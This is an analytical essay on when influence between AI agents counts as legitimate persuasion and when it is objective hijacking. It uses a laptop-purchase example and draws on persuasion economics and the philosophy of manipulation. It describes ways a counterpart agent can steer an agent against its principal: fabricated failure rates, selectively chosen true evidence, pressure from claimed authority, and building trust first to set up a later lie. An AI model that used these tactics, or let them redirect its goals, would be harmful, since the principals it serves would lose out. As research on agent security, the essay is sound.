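# Legitimate persuasion and objective hijacking between AI agents

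## Agents, principals and counterparts

Objective hijacking happens when one AI agent illegitimately changes the goal that another pursues. Legitimate persuasion can change the other agent's behaviour just as much. Both work through messages, often in the same conversation and the same polite tone, and there is no agreed account of what makes persuasion acceptable and hijacking not.

The problem is practical because agents now deal with each other on people's behalf. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested two such settings in *Inter-Agent Influence*: pairs of assistants that negotiate a meeting time for different users, and pairs of research agents that share a forum while working for the same person or organisation. They point out that influence between agents is often benign or even desirable, since agents that bargain or correct each other's errors must be able to change what the other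 does.

### How an agent works

A large language model is a program that reads text and produces more text. Training fixes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as such a model with two layers of software around it. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as input, and the scaffold gives the model access to particular tools and services. The system runs in a loop, so the agent can work through a problem in several steps and try something else when a step fails. If a buyer's agent needs a price, the model writes a request in a set format, and the harness runs the lookup and adds the answer to the text the model reads next. The buyer's agent can exchange messages with a seller's agent in the same way.

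*Phronix* (2026) explains that the model retains nothing from one step to the next, so it has only what the caller puts back into its prompt. The harness controls what goes into the context window, the text the model can read at one time, and the model cannot use anything the harness leaves out.

### Whom the agent works for

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. AI developers took the term from law and economics. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses it for the parties on whose behalf Claude acts and whose instructions it should give weight to: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the users of those products. Other parties to a conversation are not principals. One of Anthropic's examples is an AI agent that negotiates with Claude for a different person.

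An agent's counterparts are the other agents in the dialogue that are not its principals. They need not be opponents. When one copy of Claude directs several others, the others are its counterparts, because Anthropic wants the directing copy to treat what they send back as information and not as orders.

In a negotiation, Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. If a counterpart's message contains an instruction, Claude should take note of that fact and then act on its principals' guidance. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent rulebook for OpenAI's models, gets to a similar place through message roles. Every message carries a label such as system, developer, user or tool, and the label fixes how much authority its instructions have. Tool results and quoted text have none unless a higher-ranking instruction grants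 it. (OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.)

These rules establish who may give orders but offer much less guidance on persuasion. An agent can refuse every order from a counterpart and still adopt the counterpart's view because the counterpart gave it a reason, or something that looked like one.

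### Everything arrives as text

Even the rules about orders are harder to apply because the model receives orders and information through the same channel. The principal's instructions, a product test from the web and a counterpart's sales pitch all become tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, in one context window. The model processes them all with the same attention mechanism, which lets each token affect how the model reads the others. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) points out that nothing built into this mechanism marks one token as an instruction and another as data. Models learn the difference in training, from position, formatting and statistical patterns.

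Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned this observation into a theorem. Take one of the model's internal representations and ask whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If the two are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guesser goes wrong with probability

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two groups of representations lie. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they coincide. Words such as "should" and "help" occur in instructions and in data alike, and the model gives them the same initial representation in both. So at that first stage there is always some overlap, and always some error. For the later stages of processing, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of proving it, and their result does not apply to systems in which separate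 software decides which actions to allow.

The proposed standard for a secure system matters more for persuasion than the theorem does. It allows outside text some influence, since banning all influence would rule out ordinary question answering, but it requires that decisions such as whether to authorise a tool depend on what the text means and not on how it is encoded. A system could meet this standard perfectly and still let a counterpart persuade it to do almost anything, provided the counterpart used plain English.

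*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) provides some evidence on how well current models keep their sources apart. It gave 14 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) sets of instructions that no single reply could satisfy, such as five different ways of capitalising a field name. It kept the wording fixed and changed where each instruction appeared. When two conflicting instructions shared one message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one followed the first, depending on the model. When the instructions were in separate messages, only 23% to 63% did. When an operator's policy at the very start conflicted with later instructions, every Qwen model followed the later instruction in most cases, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the policy when they acted at all. By a keyword count, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed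 one of two conflicting instructions flagged or hedged the conflict.

The test used blunt instructions about formats, files and tools rather than arguments, and it did not include the strongest closed models. Still, a sentence's position often determined whose instruction the model carried out, even though position is no reason to obey it.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a mature solution as one in which a model can get information from untrusted content, but the content cannot change the model's goals, permissions or tool policies. This is a sensible aim for security, but it assumes that someone can distinguish changes in information from changes in goals, which is the hard part in cases of persuasion.

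### Objectives, ends and means

The delegated objective is what the principal has asked the agent to achieve, including any limits and any room for discretion. Sometimes a principal can write it down almost completely. In the bargaining experiments of *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), each agent's prompt gives its role, the limit on the price it may agree to and a formula for what a deal is worth to it. The agents can try to persuade each other through a messaging tool. Outside experiments, the instructions are usually less complete, and the agent has to fill in the rest. Anthropic tells Claude to consider the person's final goals as well as the immediate request, along with standards the person might never think to mention, such as not switching a project to a different programming language.

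The effective objective is what the agent's choices aim at, regardless of its instructions. It can diverge from the delegated objective even when no counterpart interferes. OpenAI lists misalignment and misunderstanding of the task as causes, alongside third parties who mislead the model. Objective hijacking covers only cases in which a counterpart illegitimately changes the effective objective. What makes such a change illegitimate is disputed.

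An agent's ends are what it pursues for their own sake or by mandate, and its means are what it chooses in order to reach them. If a principal tells an agent to equip an office cheaply, low cost is the agent's end and a particular laptop is a means. But for the principal, low cost is presumably a means to something else, such as having money left for salaries, so the line between ends and means depends partly on how much of the principal's thinking the agent treats as part of its mandate.

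How long a change lasts also matters. During a conversation, a counterpart's messages change the session's context, not the model's weights. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) likens this context to short-term or working memory. The effect ends when the harness clears the context, but stored notes can make it last longer. Many agents save notes that the harness reloads in a later session, by which time a counterpart's claim may look like the agent's own conclusion. The agent can redo the reasoning if a note records a test result, but not if it only says "always prefer model B". If a developer later trains the model on its old conversations, the counterpart's messages can change the weights too.

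### Two laptops and six messages

Researchers have already used language models as buyers and sellers. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a buyer agent and a seller agent negotiate over real consumer products. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) models a market in which each side's preferences are private and the agents exchange free-form messages and structured contract proposals.

A buyer's agent must buy laptops at the lowest total cost, which is the price plus the failure rate multiplied by the cost of a failure. It starts with these figures:

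| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | £600 | £660 |
| Believed failure rate | 10% | 5% |
| Cost of a failure | £400 | £400 |
| Expected total cost | £640 | £680 |

It should buy A, which is £40 cheaper per machine. A's failure rate would have to rise above 20% before B became the better buy, since 600 + 0.20 × 400 = 680. Evidence that B is more reliable would not change the choice by itself, because B would cost £660 even if it never failed.

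The seller's agent has the job of selling B. It might send any of six messages.

1. A verifiable test that shows A failing 25% of the time. The buyer's agent can check it. A's total becomes 600 + 0.25 × 400 = £700, and B is now £20 cheaper.
2. True evidence, selected to favour B. Every report is accurate, but the seller's agent has left out the ones in which A did well. If the selection pushes the buyer's estimate of A's failure rate above 20%, the agent buys B.
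3. An argument that the buyer's principal would care about repairability, which the principal never mentioned. With the cost of a failure fixed at £400, nothing in the formula changes. The argument works only if the agent gives repairability a weight of its own, worth more than £40 a machine.
4. Repeated pressure and claimed authority. Over many turns the seller's agent insists on B and claims the standing to settle the matter. It adds no fact about either laptop.
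5. A false failure rate. Any invented figure for A above 20% will do, and at 25% the buyer's sums come out just as they do after message 1.
6. A request to aim at the best deal for both sides. B costs the buyer £40 more, so it is the better joint deal whenever the seller earns over £40 more on a B than on an A.

Each of these messages could lead the agent to order B, so we can learn very little from the order alone about whether the agent used new information to do its job better or stopped doing the job its principal gave it. After messages 1 and 5, even the arithmetic in its records could be identical.

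The messages are also hard to divide into those that change an agent's beliefs and those that change its aim. Message 1 changes only an estimate, and message 6 changes only the aim. Message 3 could be either a correct reading of what the principal wanted all along or a new aim that suits the seller. Message 5 raises a different problem. An agent that believes the lie is still trying to minimise cost, so someone can turn an agent against its principal's interests without changing its objective.

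### Where the line might run

Ethics already distinguishes several kinds of influence between people. Rational persuasion changes someone's mind through relevant evidence and sound argument. Coercion changes behaviour by threatening or imposing penalties. Manipulation works against the target's reasoning without coercing them, though its exact definition is disputed. For example, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, count deception as a kind of manipulation, while Smith and colleagues treat it as a separate category. El-Sayed and colleagues also concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on the benefits of exercise while shaming the client about their body.

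That vocabulary suits targets who have their own goals, but an agent gets its goals from a principal, who is a third party to the exchange. A sender might respect the agent's reasoning entirely and still lead it away from what its principal asked for.

When a counterpart's message changes what an agent does, then, what makes the change legitimate persuasion, and what makes it an illegitimate rewriting of the agent's objective? Five views compete:

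- Any rational response to evidence is legitimate, whoever supplies the evidence and whatever they hope to gain.
- Legitimacy depends on how the influence works, and in particular on whether it engages the agent's reasoning or gets around it.
- A counterpart may change an agent's beliefs, and through them its choice of means, but not its ends.
- A good enough argument may give an agent new ends as well as new beliefs.
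- The principal's endorsement decides, whether the principal gives it in advance, gives it afterwards or would give it if fully informed.

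## The view that any rational response to evidence is legitimate

On the most permissive of the five views, persuasion is legitimate whenever an agent responds rationally to evidence, whatever the persuader's motive. Suppose a rival manufacturer correctly tells a buyer's agent that a laptop breaks down a quarter of the time, and the agent weighs the figure properly and changes its order. The agent has the same aim as before and reasons in the same way, and only its information has changed. The rival may have sent the figure purely out of greed, but the figure is as true as it would be coming from a consumer magazine, and the rival's greed does not affect the agent's aim or reasoning.

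The view also has practical attractions. Sellers usually know their goods best and rarely discuss them except to sell them, so a principal who barred its agent from learning from interested parties would lose much of the useful information in a market. The view also makes it unnecessary to guess at the speaker's motives, because the only test is whether the listener drew the right conclusion from the evidence it had.

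*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) gives a reason to think most persuasion is of this harmless-looking kind. The easiest way to persuade people to do something is to convince them that it is in their interests, and the easiest way to do that is to find something that really is. Binder compares a persuader to a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares and profits from the difference between the two prices. Someone who knows what many people want can spot trades they have missed, show each of them true evidence that the trade is a good one, and take a cut. Lyndon Johnson did this as Democratic leader in the US Senate. He treated all 203 committee seats as potential trades and persuaded senators to swap assignments for ones they valued more. He became immensely powerful even though many of them disliked and distrusted him.

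An AI system could search for such deals on a far larger scale, so Binder treats rational persuasion as a lower bound on how persuasive AI could become. Binder illustrates the argument with one historical example but does not measure how much persuasion works this way, and Johnson also cajoled and harassed people. Binder does not think rational persuasion is safe. Everyone may gain from their own deal and still wish the dealmaker had less power, but anyone who refuses gives up the whole benefit of their deal and does almost nothing to stop the others from accepting. A defender of the permissive view can agree with all of this and still hold that Johnson wronged no senator by offering a better committee.

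### Updating on a test

Philosophers and economists usually judge a listener's response by Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the listener's confidence in a hypothesis H before it receives the evidence E, P(E | H) is how likely E would be if H were true, and P(E) is how likely E was overall. The left-hand side is the confidence the listener should have afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this update as a procedure in which the listener sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they add up to one.

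Message 1 was a verifiable test in which A failed 25% of the time. The buyer's agent believes that the rate is 10%, and how far the test should change its estimate depends on how firmly it believes this. Suppose its belief is worth as much as a record of 20 laptops with 2 failures. In the standard model for estimating rates, Bayes' rule then amounts to adding the new laptops to the old ones. If the seller tested 20 laptops and 5 failed, the new estimate is 7/40, or 17.5%, and A is still cheaper, at £670 in total against £680 for B. If the seller tested 100 and 25 failed, the estimate is 27/120, or 22.5%, and A costs £690, which makes B £10 cheaper. The total of £700 given earlier for message 1 assumes a failure rate of 25%, which is the right estimate only if the test was very large. Given this prior belief, a 25% failure rate justifies switching to B only if the seller tested more than 40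 laptops.

This standard does not specify what the listener should believe before seeing the evidence. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent starting beliefs, while objective Bayesians also require them to be unbiased. By the subjective standard, an agent that began almost certain that A was junk could read a glowing review of A, order B anyway, and still count as rational.

Bayes' rule also requires E to be everything the listener has just learned. From message 1, the buyer's agent learns that 25 of 100 laptops failed and that the seller of B chose to tell it this.

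### Listening to someone who wants a sale

Economists have worked out in some detail how a rational listener should treat a speaker with an interest in the outcome. Most of their models make one of two assumptions, which Kartik (2009) describes in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* as the extremes of a continuum. Either the speaker can say anything without penalty, which economists call cheap talk, or the listener can verify what the speaker says, so the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie.

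Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed cheap talk and found that the speaker in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies. For example, suppose a supplier knows how many laptops an office needs, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and wants the office to order 10 more than that. If the office trusted exact numbers, the supplier would add 10 to each. The office would learn to subtract 10, the supplier would add 20, and exact numbers would soon be useless. But a vaguer code can work, in which the supplier says "few" when the need is below 30 and "many" when it is above. The office orders 15 in response to "few" and 65 in response to "many", the middle of each range. When the need is exactly 30, the supplier wants an order of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. It therefore prefers the smaller order when the need is below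 30 and the larger one when it is above, so it has no reason to misreport. If the supplier wanted 25 extra laptops instead of 10, even this code would fail.

The closer the two sides' preferences are, the more the listener can gain from the conversation. In the two extreme cases described in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the speaker can reveal everything if their interests are identical, and talk is no more useful than babbling if one side's gain is always the other's loss. The seller of B wants to sell B whatever A's failure rate is. Its claim that A often fails, made without proof, should therefore not change a rational buyer's beliefs, because the seller would have made the same claim even if A rarely failed. Message 5, the false failure rate, won't persuade such a buyer unless the seller can also fake the proof.

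Persuasion works differently when the listener can check the speaker's claims. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may be vague, but cannot lie. If it announces that the box contains at least six apples, a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If it announces nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and discloses the true number.

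Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman conceals is bad for the product, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best to conceal nothing that matters. In a variant, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the least favourable one reported.

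These results depend on the buyer knowing that the seller has something to withhold. Suppose that only half of all sellers of B have ever tested A, and that half of those tests come out well for A. Sellers whose test went badly for A publish it, and the rest stay silent. Out of 100 sellers, 25 publish, 25 hide a good result for A, and 50 have nothing to hide. A rational buyer should therefore think there is a one in three chance that a silent seller is hiding something, which is far too low to force the seller to disclose it.

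Requiring sellers to declare their interest does not always help customers, according to *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022). In its model, a seller discloses information about an item's value to steer customers towards more profitable items, and the customers do not know which items those are. If a rule makes the profits public, the seller can no longer steer customers and may stop disclosing information, which can leave customers worse off. This supports the permissive view's claim that a self-interested motive is not in itself an objection.

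### The prosecutor's investigation

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed how a speaker can steer even a perfectly rational listener without lying or hiding anything.

A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Both initially think guilt is 30% likely. The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run. The law requires him to report the full outcome, and the judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation and why.

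Imagine 100 such defendants, 30 of them guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits them all. With a perfect one, she convicts 30. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that is deliberately blunt. It points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and also for 30 of the 70 innocent ones, which is a false-alarm rate of 3/7. It clears the other 40. When the result points to guilt, the judge applies Bayes' rule:

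P(guilty | result) = (1 × 0.3) / (1 × 0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough to convict, so she convicts 60 defendants out of 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

The prosecutor cannot win convictions in more than 60 percent of cases. If the judge updates correctly, her beliefs after the investigation must average out to the belief she started with, because otherwise she could predict which way the evidence would move her and should have moved already. If her belief in guilt ends up at 0.5 or higher in a share q of cases, her average belief is at least 0.5 × q. That average has to be 0.3, so q can be at most 0.6. The prosecutor reaches this limit when the judge is certain that the defendants she acquits are innocent and her belief in the guilt of the others is exactly 0.5, the minimum for conviction. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this averaging condition is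 the only limit that correct updating places on the beliefs a speaker can bring about.

A seller who designs the laptop test is in the same position as the prosecutor. The buyer's estimate of A's failure rate must average 10% across the possible test results, and the buyer switches to B only if the estimate reaches 20%. The seller could therefore sell B at most half the time to a buyer that would otherwise never have bought it.

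So a judge who updates correctly can still be steered, though it is less clear that she has grounds to complain. Without an investigation she makes 30 mistakes by acquitting guilty people, and with the prosecutor's investigation she makes 30 by convicting innocent people. By her own measure she is equally well off in both cases, so the prosecutor gets all the benefit of the evidence. A perfect investigation would have prevented all her mistakes.

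But her measure counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If the public she serves thinks it much worse to convict the innocent, the prosecutor has replaced 30 mistakes with 30 that are much worse in the public's view, without ever reasoning badly. An agent whose instructions leave out part of what its principal cares about is vulnerable in the same way.

The model assumes that the speaker cannot distort or conceal a result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is close to the truth in some settings, such as drug trials that researchers must register in advance and taste tests that a drinks company runs in public. Where the speaker has more freedom to shade the results, the listener trusts the results less, and the speaker's average gain is never larger than in this model. The 60% conviction rate is therefore the highest a prosecutor can achieve, and he achieves it by committing in advance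 to report every result truthfully.

### Arguments and interpretations

Much of what agents send each other is argument that contains no new facts, and the Bayesian standard doesn't explain how a reasoner could learn from it. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) explains that standard Bayesianism requires complete confidence in every logical truth. An ideal reasoner has therefore already drawn every conclusion that follows from its beliefs and can learn nothing from a valid proof. Taken literally, this would make it irrational ever to change one's mind because of an argument alone.

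Pettigrew thinks this is too strict for real reasoners. Suppose a first-year logic student works through the truth table for an unfamiliar formula. The student is not irrational to doubt the formula at the start, or to grow more confident as each row comes out true. Building on a 1967 idea of Ian Hacking's, Pettigrew proposes to judge reasoners against the possibilities they have not yet ruled out, even if some of these are logically impossible. A proof then rules out possibilities as an observation does, so the permissive view can cover sound arguments as well as evidence.

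Speakers have many opportunities to supply such arguments, because useful patterns are hard to find but easy to check. *Fact-Free Learning* (Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of Ann, who thinks that Russia might start a war against a Western country. Bob asks her to name wars between two democracies. She can hardly think of any outside colonial wars, and decides that Russia may be less dangerous than she thought. Bob has only suggested that she sort the wars she knows of by type of government, without telling her any new fact about them.

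Aragones and colleagues prove that finding the best small set of explanatory variables in a body of data belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Checking every set of 13 variables out of 100 would take over 22 years at ten million sets per second. No agent can search its own knowledge completely, so a counterpart can always point out something true that the agent has overlooked, and can choose which true thing to point out. If Bob had asked Ann to sort the same wars by whether the countries had large armies, she might have ended up more worried.

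Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study speakers who cannot change the facts and can only offer a way to interpret them. Suppose an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded, and the chance of success was in fact the same throughout. An investor who assumes this, and who began with no idea what the chance was, should put the next company's chance of success at 4/7, or 57%. The entrepreneur's promoter suggests that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. An investor who accepts this would put the chance at 4/5, or 80%.

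The promoter's story is false, but it fits the record better than the true one. If the chance of success never changed, the probability of this exact sequence of failures and successes is 1/60. If it changed after the second company, the probability is 1/12. An investor who adopts whichever story makes the known facts more likely will choose the false one. More data may not help, because a longer record gives the promoter more points at which to claim that the chance changed.

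There are limits to this. In another example, an investor thinks 20% of managed funds are good and will buy into one only if the chance that it is good reaches 50%. After a fund has a good year, the investor puts that chance at 43%. If the broker claims that only good funds have good years, the investor should be suspicious, because good years would then be rarer than the investor believes. But a milder story fits the evidence as well as the investor's own and raises the estimate to 57%, which is enough for a sale.

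Unlike the judge, these listeners can end up worse off on average than if nobody had spoken to them. A defender of the permissive view will answer that they were not rational. Schwartzstein and Sunderam do assume a naive listener, who has no prior opinion about how plausible each story is and ignores the fact that the speaker made it up after seeing the data. They report that their main results survive with a more sceptical listener. By Bayes' rule, an investor who had given the promoter's story a one in ten chance beforehand would now give it 36%, and would put the probability of success at 65% instead of 80%. This is a good answer for listeners who already had an opinion of the story, but an agent that first hears a story from its counterpart has to form that prior opinion on the spot, and Bayes' rule does not determine what it should be.

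### Messages 1 and 2

Message 1 is the strongest example for the permissive view. The buyer's agent can check the test, the failure rate directly affects the cost it has to minimise, and if the test was big enough, the agent is right to switch. The seller's motive doesn't change this, and it is hard to see why a principal would object. If the seller designed the test, the agent should ask how, but once the seller reveals its methods, the agent can interpret the result.

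Message 2, the true but selected evidence, is more difficult. Suppose the seller has ten reports on A, each covering 20 laptops. Three of the reports record 5 failures each, the other seven record 1 each, and the seller sends only the first three. If the buyer's agent simply adds these to its earlier record, it estimates a failure rate of 17/80, or 21%, and buys B. With all ten reports, it would have estimated 24/220, or 11%, bought A and saved about £36 a machine.

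An agent that knows there are ten reports should not be misled by this. Following Milgrom, it can assume that the seven missing reports show no failures, which puts A's failure rate at about 8%, and buy A. The seven reports are in fact slightly worse for A than that, so the seller gains nothing by withholding them. An agent that ignores the missing reports has not responded rationally, so the permissive view does not approve the result. The same message can therefore be legitimate when one agent reads it but not covered by the view when another does, which makes the view awkward for a platform that wants to write rules about messages.

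If the agent has no idea how many reports exist, it may correctly weigh the three it has, allow for some chance that there are others, and still buy the wrong laptop. The permissive view implies that this persuasion is legitimate. Its defenders can reply that any evidence sometimes misleads, and that a listener who has judged sellers' habits correctly will not go wrong on average. They can add that every advocate selects evidence, so a ban on selection would rule out most advocacy. The agent can also protect itself by asking whether the seller has any other reports. The seller must then produce them, lie and risk exposure, or refuse to answer, which is itself informative.

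These replies make the listener responsible for drawing the right inferences, which is reasonable if it reasons this well. Whether current language models do is a question of fact. A seller's agent that has dealt with thousands of buyers' agents may know which inferences they fail to draw, and can choose its three reports to exploit those failures. The permissive view allows criticism of the buyer's agent for its reasoning but not of the seller, even though many people would think that choosing true evidence in order to mislead is wrong in itself.

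## The view that legitimacy depends on how the influence works

On this view, influence is legitimate when it works through the listener's reasoning, and illegitimate when it gets around that reasoning or works against it. A seller who selects true reports in order to mislead can therefore be at fault, even if a more careful buyer would have noticed. The view fits the way people ordinarily complain about manipulation. Its difficulty is that philosophers still disagree, after decades of work, about what manipulation is.

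The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) uses the example of Irving to introduce the problem. Irving wants Tonya to do X, but she plans to do Y. The reasons he has given her haven't worked, so he might now exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty, nag her, lead her to doubt her own judgement or threaten to sulk. Most people would call these tactics manipulative, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

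### Bypassing, trickery and pressure

One natural answer is that manipulation bypasses reason. A clear case would be a subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without their noticing it, though real ones probably can't do this. But none of Irving's tactics bypasses Tonya's reasoning so completely. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum therefore define manipulation more loosely as hidden influence, which the target isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This explains why misdirection seems manipulative, and why manipulation seems to threaten people's control over their own choices, since nobody can examine an influence they haven't noticed. But nagging can also seem manipulative, and a teenager who keeps asking for a new phone hides neither the influence nor the aim.

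Defining manipulation as any non-rational influence would include nagging again, but it would also include far too much else. Few people would call it manipulative to show a smoker graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, or to wear a smart suit to an interview. Yet the pictures may tell the smoker nothing new, and the suit is poor evidence of what the candidate is like on other days.

Other philosophers think of manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, and Anne Barnhill adds that the result is typically not in the target's interest. Shakespeare's Iago fits this account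 well, because he gives Othello false beliefs, unfounded suspicions and unjustified jealousy. The account fits less well if Tonya gives in because Irving will sulk otherwise. She may be right that he will, in which case he has pressured her without tricking her.

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King treat manipulation as a form of pressure that falls between coercion and rational persuasion. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that refusing a drug will upset him. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms. The patient could have refused, so this isn't coercion, but the doctor's reasons didn't persuade the patient either. The account covers nagging and emotional blackmail, but not Iago, who manipulates Othello without pressuring him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most defenders of the account claim only that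 some manipulation is pressure.

Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure leaves it unclear why the two belong together. In 2025 Noggle suggested that both work by inducing a mistake. On this view, trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure makes people act against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will work and thinks influences are manipulative in degrees, with no clear boundary. Barnhill has more recently argued that for many practical purposes the definition matters less than finding the feature of an influence that people object to and asking whether it is a problem. That is a sensible approach to messages between agents, where the word "manipulation" may not fit.

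### Turning someone's reasoning to use

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) argues that manipulators often need their targets to reason well. In its main example, Jones is running for president and wants the votes of religious conservatives. He is very sceptical about God and Scripture, but he quotes the Bible at his rallies. Voters infer that he is like them, which gives them a reason to vote for him. Jones's plan depends on voters drawing that inference, so he hasn't bypassed their reasoning.

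A defender of the bypassing account could reply that Jones corrupted the voters' reasoning by giving them a false premise. Gorin answers with cases in which nothing goes wrong in the target's reasoning. Manipulators choose reasons for their effect, and good reasons are often the most effective. Suppose someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To win your trust, they spend those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, but they have to leave the country before they can tell the lie. You had good reason to trust them and everything they told you was true, but if you later read about the plan in their diary, you would probably feel that they had manipulated you. In another case, a candidate who cares only about global warming campaigns on popular policies chosen to win, then enacts her unpopular climate policy. Gorin thinks she manipulated the people who voted for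 the popular policies, even if those policies were the right ones.

A seller's agent could send accurate test results for months, until the buyer's agent has saved a note that this seller is reliable, and then send a false failure rate. Anyone who judged each message separately would find nothing wrong until the false one.

Massimo Renzo has developed the idea that manipulation works through people's reasoning instead of bypassing it. On his account, manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that accounts like this have to say which reasons they mean, because the reasons someone has given their beliefs can differ from the reasons they have given the facts. For a buyer's agent, the reasons its instructions give it can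 also differ from the reasons its principal actually has. Message 3, about repairability, may fit the principal's reasons better than the instructions do.

Manipulation may be wrong because of the manipulator's attitude. Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that manipulators are negligent because they don't care whether their method of influence helps the target see reasons. The main test is whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons to the target. Manipulators fail this test because they would have used whatever worked. This account covers both trickery and pressure, and it doesn't require an intention to mislead. It also allows honest advertising. Someone who puts up a poster describing the real benefits of a medicine need not care about the aims of everyone who walks past.

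But if the seller's agent would have sent a false failure rate to sell more laptops, the test makes even message 1 manipulative, although that message is a true and checkable report. The buyer's agent reasoned well and its principal saved money, so it would be odd to say that anyone hijacked the agent. Klenk gives us a good reason to distrust this seller in future. But to decide whether a counterpart has hijacked an agent, we need to know what happened to the agent's reasoning, and we can't determine that from the sender's attitude.

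### Sound arguments with something left out

In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) examines a speaker who never says anything false or unreasonable. Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice, and she knows facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her position. She accepts that they are true but thinks they would mislead him, so she doesn't mention them.

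Breakey calls this rational manipulation. It occurs when all of these conditions hold:

- The speaker aims to persuade the listener of a claim.
- The speaker believes that the claim is true and justified.
- The speaker knows of something true that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
- The speaker deliberately leaves this out, for fear that it would mislead the listener.
- The listener has no compelling reason to expect such an omission.

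An omission counts only if the speaker is trying to control the conclusion. Leaving something out for lack of time or to keep the discussion on the subject doesn't count.

Breakey argues that Anna took a decision that was Bob's to make, even if she used good arguments to lead him to a true belief. Bob presumably wanted to judge on all the evidence he would find relevant, and her method would have failed if he had known about it. Anna may also be wrong, and by hiding the evidence she lost the chance for Bob to correct her. Even if she is right, Bob may give up his belief as soon as he comes across the facts she withheld. He could have looked for those facts himself, but so could most people who believe a lie.

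The condition about expectations exempts much ordinary persuasion. People expect salespeople and negotiators to present their own side, so they can allow for bias and look elsewhere for what was left out. Problems arise when the role is unclear. If your best friend sells cars, you might expect them to put the friendship first and tell you about a model's faults. A shop's AI assistant that introduces itself as a shopping adviser creates the same confusion, and another agent may assume its advice is impartial.

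### What kind of conversation it is

Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe worked out a more general account of such expectations. They distinguished several kinds of dialogue, each with its own goal, and argued that the kind of dialogue determines which moves the speakers may make. Walton, in *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, lists seven kinds, of which these four matter most for agents:

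| Dialogue | Starting point | What each side tries to do | What is normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A conflict of opinions | Win the other side over | Giving only the evidence that helps one's own case |
| Inquiry | A need for proof | Find and verify evidence | Working together from premises that are firmly established |
| Negotiation | A conflict of interests | Get what it most wants | Trading concessions |
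| Deliberation | A practical choice | Find the best course of action | Sharing information and preferences |

In this model the parties agree at the start on the kind of dialogue they are having, so the same words can be acceptable in one conversation and out of order in another. Walton's *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (1993) gives the example of a warning that is really a threat, which can be a legitimate tactic in a negotiation but has no place in a discussion meant to settle what is true. A seller's agent may reasonably warn that the price of B goes up on Friday. If it offers the same warning as evidence that B is reliable, the buyer's agent should ignore it.

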